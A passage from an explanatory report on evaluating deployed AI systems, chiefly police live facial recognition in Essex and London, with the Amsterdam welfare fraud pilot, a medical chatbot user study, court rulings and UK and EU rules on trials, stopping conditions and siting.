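Organisers who check the results repeatedly, and stop as soon as they see a significant difference, are more likely to mistake chance for a real difference. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, a fair system has about a 14% chance of appearing unfair at least once. The organisers can fix the number of scans in advance, or use a stricter significance level at each check so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%.

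The trial needs a separate rule for stopping early if the system causes harm. Suppose a police force expects one false alert in 300,000 scans and agrees to stop if there are five or more in the first 600,000. If the expected rate is right, the force has about a 5% chance of stopping unnecessarily. If the true rate is four times as high, it has a 90% chance of stopping.

Some events should pause a trial the first time they happen. In January 2026, police held Alvi Choudhury in a cell for 10 hours over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. Wilding reports that a facial recognition search of stored images had wrongly suggested him as a suspect. One case is weak evidence about the error rate, but investigating it could quickly show whether officers had skipped a check that the trial depends on.

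### Amsterdam's welfare fraud pilot

Amsterdam ran a silent test of its Smart Check algorithm, then a live one, and the results differed. The algorithm scored welfare applications to decide which ones staff should investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a higher share of those it investigated. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them to meetings and visit their homes, but a flag didn't lead to automatic rejection.

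The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model show why an evaluator should choose a measure of fairness before seeing any data.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
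| Flagged share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last, where Dutch applicants did worse. The city chose the measure in the second row, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. On that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

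To correct this, the city gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had warranted an investigation and non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less weight to the rest. This removed nearly all the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the test data. But it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

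From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women 22% more often than men. The pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and hardly changed the chance that an investigation was warranted. In November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

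The extra investigations probably arose because more than half of the cases in the training data had warranted an investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for ordinary applications, and that raising it would have prevented the extra investigations. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The correction may have fitted the earlier applications too closely, the mix of applicants may have changed, or, since the pilot lasted only three months, part of the difference may have been chance.

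The City of Amsterdam had said it would determine after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for its citizens. But the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no current caseworker results to compare with the model's. If the city had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have answered that question directly and seen whether the caseworkers' mistakes had shifted towards the same groups.

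Even so, the live pilot revealed problems that the silent test had missed, and the city acted on them. The city also gave journalists several versions of the algorithm and data on how the algorithm had treated real applicants, according to the Pulitzer Center. Lighthouse Reports notes that a council of welfare recipients had also warned the city, sharply criticising the project when consulted.

### A model alone and a model in people's hands

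Some systems do harm, or fail to help, because of how people use them. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with medical advice in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or any other source they liked.

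| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

In the trial, people with a chatbot did no better than those without one. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't follow correct suggestions. A benchmark of medical knowledge would have missed these failures, and so would a test with simulated patients, which the researchers also tried. The participants were acting out scenarios, so someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more carefully or be too distressed to do so. The chatbots, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now well behind the best models. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but establishing that would take another trial with people, not just a higher test score.

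The US standards agency NIST began a programme called ARIA in 2024 that also includes people in its evaluations. It combines tests of the model, attempts by testers to make it fail, and field testing, in which people use it as they normally would. The pilot had three invented tasks: avoiding television spoilers, planning meals and giving travel directions. It produced a scoring method, the Contextual Robustness Index, but evaluators can't use these tasks to estimate harm in a hospital or on a street.

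### What went wrong in earlier police trials

Fussey and Murray's 2019 review of London's early facial recognition trials found that only 8 of 42 matches were verifiably correct. The software was much weaker than today's, but the review's criticisms of the trials' design are still useful. Fussey and Murray found that the Metropolitan Police had concentrated on technical performance and had no clear research plan for finding out whether the cameras helped policing.

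The force also changed several things at once. Yeung and Li report that the watchlist grew from about 250 people to more than 2,000 in the last few trials, and that most of the nine arrests came from those trials. The National Physical Laboratory considered the longer list a key reason for the increase. But Fussey and Murray, who observed the last six trials, found no clear relationship between the length of the list and the number of alerts. Locations, crowds and the criteria for the list had changed too. Using a short list and a long one on alternate days at the same site would have shown more clearly whether the list's length mattered.

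Mixing research with policing created another problem, because people who avoided the cameras to opt out of the research could look suspicious to officers. Fussey and Murray also found that some people were on the list for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, and that officers then arrested them for lesser offences. Counting these arrests as successes would have hidden the out-of-date records that led to them.

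South Wales Police ran 69 trials of facial recognition between 2017 and 2020. One aim was to measure its effect on crime prevention, but the researchers who evaluated the trials could not quantify that effect. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that the force's use of the technology had breached privacy, data protection and equality laws.

Yeung and Li conclude that testing AI in public is largely ungoverned, and they call for trials that are sound as research, ethical and lawful. One of their main criticisms of the London trials, according to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*, is that the police looked for wanted people without trying to assess adverse effects. Yeung and Li also consider it misleading to call these operations "trials", because the people police arrested faced real consequences. They welcome a provision in the EU's AI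 Act that requires a regulator to approve a plan before anyone tests certain high-risk systems in real conditions.

### Should people be exposed to a harm in order to measure it?

A trial of a harmful system harms people, and on a street most of them can't give meaningful consent. In Berlin, blue and white markings showed passengers which way to walk to avoid the cameras, but critics argued that everyone whose face the software analysed was a research participant and should have been asked for consent. Even the volunteers didn't know about some of the data the organisers recorded, such as the speed and temperature readings from the transmitters they carried.

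The seriousness of this objection depends on what would happen without the trial. If a police force is going to use the cameras anyway, a trial that leaves half of the sites without them reduces exposure and shows their effects. Essex's cameras, for example, scanned about 2.5 million faces before the force published any independent test of them. If a force would not otherwise use the cameras, every mistaken stop in the trial is an additional harm, and the organisers need a good reason to expect a benefit that could outweigh it.

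The required sample size also affects whether a live trial is ethical. Detecting a twofold difference in false alerts by live use alone would mean scanning faces 21 million times and wrongly flagging about 68 people. That is hard to justify when laboratory footage and silent running can provide much of the evidence without anyone being stopped. A live trial that is too small is also hard to justify, because it puts people at risk without answering the question. Live trials are easier to defend for questions that only live use can answer, such as whether officers check an alert properly before they stop someone. That may take a few hundred alerts, and independent observers beside the officers could intervene before a mistake led to an arrest.

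## Decide, set conditions and keep watching

After a trial, the evaluator usually only advises, and a police chief or an elected official decides whether the organisation may keep using the system. The decision-maker can refuse, approve the system without conditions, or approve it only for named places, watchlists, thresholds and numbers of deployments.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* describes a workshop where 30 people practised this kind of decision. Fifteen were from the police, 11 represented communities and four were academics. In small groups, they marked each of 13 uses of AI as low, medium or unacceptable risk, then wrote down which uses they would allow, what police should check first and what they should monitor.

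All three groups that rated live facial recognition chose medium risk. The workshop's conditions were that police use it only against high-harm crime, check the watchlist for bias, and publish where the cameras go and what happens as a result. All four groups that rated tools for predicting an individual's reoffending chose unacceptable risk. They objected to the idea itself, so no limit on places or thresholds would have satisfied them. The organisers recruited mostly through networks of people already working on racial bias in policing, so the ratings don't measure public opinion.

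Limits work best when they restrict whatever drives the harm. London's deployments vary so much in size that a limit of ten deployments could allow anything from about 17,000 to 560,000 scans, so a limit on scans is tighter. A usable approval might allow 300,000 scans in six months on two named streets. It might also allow at most 2,000 images, all of missing people or people wanted for violent or sexual offences, and require a named version of the software set at threshold 55.

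### What the evaluation report should contain

The decision-maker needs to see who is exposed, how often the system makes mistakes, what nobody observed, what each place gains, and what would make the organisation stop. The table gives this information for Essex, using figures from the months after the force restarted its cameras in April 2026.

| Part of the report | Figures for Essex | What the evaluator still needs |
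|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 353,000 scans in 22 deployments | How many different people passed each site, and their ethnic groups |
| Error rates | Identification rate of 89% or 51%, depending on the test. No false alerts, so the true rate is probably below 1 in 118,000 | Identification rates by group with the current software and settings |
| Unobserved outcomes | About 20 to 170 wanted people missed. 30 alerts without an intervention | Who was missed, and whether the 30 alerts were correct |
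| Benefits by place | 57 arrests | Charges at each site, and how many arrests would have happened without cameras |
| Conditions for a pause | Continuing review of alerts and outcomes | The numbers or events that would stop deployments |

An evaluation should report the uncertainty of each error rate. Before the restart, Essex had four false alerts in about 2.59 million scans. It has had none in the 353,000 scans since April, but at the earlier rate that would happen about 58% of the time, so it is not evidence that the software has improved.

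Benefits need the same care. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police at that year's Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. A report should list the 79 stops that led to no arrest beside the seven arrests.

### The Essex pause and restart

Essex Police received the Cambridge report first and stopped using the cameras while they looked into the difference it found between Black and White people. The National Physical Laboratory's report, which found no significant difference, arrived three months later.

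Accounts differ on when and why Essex Police paused deployments. The force attributes the pause to the Cambridge results, but Biometric Update reports that deployments stopped in August 2025 for an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, and the workshop paper dates the pause to March 2026. A force should publish the date of any pause, the reason and the name of whoever ordered it, so that outsiders can tell how quickly it reacted.

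During the pause, Corsight told Essex Police that it had reduced the disparity and was working on further improvements. Taylor, the scientific adviser, recommended against a threshold below 50 unless there was an exceptional need to find people, and against one above 55 because the cameras would miss more of the dangerous offenders. The Data Ethics Committee advised the force not to favour either study. The force chose 55 and started using the cameras again.

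Pausing was a sensible response to an adverse study, and the restart has answered some of the questions. Both studies and the street record suggest that false alerts are rare at 55. The cameras also find wanted people. Alerts rose from about 14 per 100,000 faces before the pause to 49 after it, but each deployment scanned about half as many faces, so alerts per deployment rose much less, from about five to eight. Better software, better sites or a different watchlist could explain the increase. If footage of the Cambridge test still exists, running it through the current software would show how much the software has changed.

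That rerun would also help answer the question that led to the pause, which was still open after the restart. The only test with volunteers on an Essex street took place before Corsight's changes, and a supplier's assurance can't replace a new test. To measure the difference between two groups to within five percentage points when about half of the people are identified, an evaluator needs about 770 independent passes per group.

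The force still doesn't routinely count how many people from each demographic group are on its watchlists, because it doesn't choose people by their personal characteristics. But the crime data it uses can reflect where police patrol and whom they search, which is a reason to count whether some groups are over-represented.

Who is on the list could matter more than the software. Suppose everyone on the list is equally likely to pass the cameras, and the cameras identify 60% of the Black people on the list who pass and 50% of the others on the list who do.

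| Black share of the watchlist | Black share of correct alerts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 15% | 17.5% |

The software's disparity raises the Black share of alerts by about a fifth or less, while the change in the list triples it. Police usually record ethnicity when they take someone into custody, so counting the people in custody images by ethnicity should take little work.

### Decide in advance what will stop the cameras

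Essex Police promise to keep reviewing alerts and outcomes, but their account of the restart doesn't specify what result would lead to another pause. Deciding this beforehand makes bad results harder to explain away. The rules below are examples, and the numbers should change with the system.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Officers arrest or search someone because of a false alert | Pause at once and investigate |
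| Three false alerts within 300,000 scans | Pause and check the photographs, settings and software |
| The supplier updates the software, or the force changes a setting | Retest on stored footage before the next deployment |
| The watchlist exceeds its agreed length, or its make-up changes markedly | Recalculate the expected alerts for each group |
| The force wants a new site or a new kind of device | Apply for a new approval |
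| Six months pass | The approval ends unless the force shows the agreed benefit |

At Essex's false-alert rate before the pause, the second rule would have about a 1% chance of stopping the cameras unnecessarily over any 300,000 scans. If the true rate were ten times as high, the chance of stopping them would be about 84%.

Someone outside the team that runs the cameras should be able to enforce these rules. The rules should also include a condition for ending a pause. For Essex, that could have been a new volunteer test showing a difference of less than five points between groups.

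New devices need separate approval because they can change who is exposed. Big Brother Watch (2026) reported in November that 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trying out handheld face recognition. A fixed camera scans everyone who passes, but an officer with a handheld device chooses whom to scan. The group found that Black and Asian people make up 7% of the population in South Wales but accounted for almost a quarter of handheld scans there. Their rate per resident was about four times that of everyone else. Testing the software's accuracy would not reveal this gap, some of which may reflect who was on the streets where officers used the devices.

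### What the High Court decided about London

Live facial recognition cameras had misidentified Shaun Thompson as his brother. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on the technology. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

The policy allows deployments in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. The judges rejected the claimants' argument that allowing deployments at hotspots gave officers so much freedom that the policy lacked the clarity human rights law requires. They found that the policy sets criteria for who can be on a watchlist and where cameras can go, and requires senior officers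 to authorise deployments and assess whether each one is proportionate.

The police identify crime hotspots from crime data, intelligence and "operational experience". The claimants considered operational experience too subjective, but the court took it to mean the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge rather than one officer's hunch.

William Page, a legal academic, explains on the law blog Inforrm that the force divides London into hexagons and scores each using three years of crime data. Hotspots are the top quarter of hexagons in each command area, so a quarter qualify however much crime there is, and a hotspot in a quiet area could have less crime than an ordinary street elsewhere. Hexagons where crime is rising fastest also count. If the rate of increase were unrelated to the level of crime, about 44% of hexagons would qualify one way or the other.

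Big Brother Watch says its expert evidence showed that the policy permits cameras across the vast majority of the city. The judges refused to admit the expert reports, by a Professor Utley, because they concerned the technology's geographical reach or effectiveness, and the court had to decide only whether the policy was lawful. In response to the claim that police could choose any crowded street, the judges pointed out that the number of passers-by is not a criterion for choosing a site, and that hotspots include both busy and quiet places. An evaluator still needs the number of passers-by to estimate exposure.

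The judgment is strong evidence that the policy was clear enough to be lawful, but little evidence about harm. The court said it was not concerned with the technology's merits as a policing tool. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. The judges accepted that a policy authorising discrimination might be unlawful, but the evidence before them did not persuade them that this one was. According to Page, they also declined to consider permanent cameras and treated the possible reuse of one watchlist at two locations as a matter of how police apply the policy, which was outside the case.

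The legal action changed who could be on the lists. Big Brother Watch reports that after it began, the force removed broad categories covering victims, people at risk of harm and associates of others on the lists. The group also disclosed that the force had paid Thompson a settlement. Thompson said he would seek an appeal, and the group started raising money for it, but there appears to have been no appeal judgment by early December 2026.

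### The deputy mayor's reply

In February 2026, Zoë Garbett called on the Metropolitan Police to stop using live facial recognition. If the force kept using it, she wanted the force to ensure that deployments were free from bias and to publish assessments of its watchlists, locations and tactics, according to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026).

Comer-Schwartz, the deputy mayor for policing, replied on 9 April. She cited the National Physical Laboratory's test as assurance about bias in the software at the threshold the force uses. Her published sentence appears to be missing a "not", since its literal meaning is that the test found significant bias by race and gender.

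Even with the missing word restored, the reply answers a different question, because a test of the software can't show who is on London's lists or which Londoners pass the cameras most often. Comer-Schwartz pointed out that the force publishes each deployment's location, alerts and arrests, but those records don't show who was there.

Her office asked the government for national standards with approved ways of testing for bias, independent scrutiny of authorisations, and a "serious harm" threshold for intrusive tools. That threshold would resemble the workshop's first condition.

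### Is siting any of the evaluator's business?

Comer-Schwartz also wrote that using live facial recognition is a decision for the police alone, because of their operational independence. Some people would similarly argue that evaluators should not make such decisions. Deciding which streets to watch means weighing some residents' safety against others' privacy, and evaluators are not elected to do that. An evaluator who declares a site unfair may be presenting a political opinion as a technical finding.

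This is a good reason for evaluators not to choose the sites, but it doesn't justify leaving sites out of the evaluation. A doctor can tell a patient the risks of an operation without deciding whether the patient should have it. Before choosing, the decision-maker should know how many people each site would expose, and how often. A report that leaves this out isn't neutral, because readers will tend to assume the average error rate describes everyone's risk.

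In London, hardly anyone outside the police has had the job of assessing the sites. The laboratory tested the software, the court ruled on the policy's clarity, and the deputy mayor deferred to the police. Garbett's researchers tried to assess the sites, but had to work with approximate locations.

Evaluators make value judgments, for example when they choose between harm per scan and harm per resident. They can deal with this by reporting both and explaining what each one measures.

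### The case for concentrating cameras in high-crime areas

People who live where crime is common have the most to gain when police arrest violent offenders, and may resent an outsider's demand that police spread the cameras evenly. Equal exposure could also be wasteful. If police make 300,000 scans a year in a place like Croydon, where they made one arrest for about every 2,600 faces scanned in 2026, they can expect about 115 arrests. If they move half of the scans to an area with a tenth of the arrest rate, they can expect about 63. The number of false alerts would stay about the same, and many more people would be scanned for little benefit. Trials of hot-spot policing found that concentrated patrols reduce crime, which gives some support to concentrating the cameras too.

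The argument depends on local people being safer. The Home Office reports that overall crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. These falls are large, but like the police figures for Fairfield ward, they are not compared with changes in similar areas, so the cameras' contribution is unknown.

Arrests are better documented, but their benefit isn't always local. A man arrested in Croydon may be wanted for an attack on the other side of London. People there benefit from his arrest, while the burden of being scanned falls on shoppers in Croydon. An evaluator can measure how often this happens by recording where each alleged offence took place.

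Residents should also have a say in whether the benefits justify the harms. National surveys reach too few of them. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) draws on a representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, which would include only about 25 people from the whole borough of Croydon. A police force could survey people near a proposed site, including those who avoid it, after showing them the expected numbers of scans, stops and arrests. It should report the answers by age and ethnic group, because a majority in favour may include few of the people officers are most likely to stop.

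Concentrated use can be justified if residents benefit and accept the conditions. The published evidence for Croydon is good on arrests but weak on crime.

### What the law asks about the context of use

British police must follow human rights, equality and data protection law when they use face recognition, but no single law sets out what an evaluation must contain. A government standard for publishing information about algorithms is mandatory for central departments but not for police. The workshop paper found that police forces had published only two records under this standard as of 2025.

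On 4 November 2026, the Home Office announced plans for a law on face recognition and similar technologies. The plans include independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, a code of practice, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force that breaks the rules. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the framework would cover England and Wales and require proper evaluation and continuing review.

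The proposed rule that comes closest to addressing context of use would let police deploy the technology only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. London's watchlist has about 18,500 images, so officers could believe that of almost any busy street. A laboratory study that ignores sites and watchlists could satisfy a requirement for a bias test alone, so the code of practice will need to require testing that covers both.

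These plans are not yet law. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed them on 17 November in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how necessity and proportionality would be measured and who would judge whether each use of the technology works. At that time, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework, before Parliament. A week later, the Home Affairs Committee announced in *New inquiry* (2026) that it would examine whether police technologies deliver their intended benefits.

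The EU's AI Act addresses the context of use more directly. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public except for listed purposes, such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. Each use needs approval from a court or independent authority, with limits on time, place and the people sought. These rules have applied since February 2025.

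Before using live facial recognition under one of the exceptions, police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Act also requires one from public bodies that use most other high-risk systems. The assessment must describe how long and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect in that setting, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. That covers much of the evaluation report described above, though the Act doesn't require the assessment to measure benefits at each site.

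Outsiders may struggle to check these assessments. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, notes that high-risk systems used by police are exempt from many of the EU register's transparency requirements. Critics cited in the workshop paper also think the Act's exceptions for law enforcement are broad enough to permit much of what it appears to restrict.

The EU AI Act's general duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing. An evaluator in the EU should therefore check which date now applies to the system.
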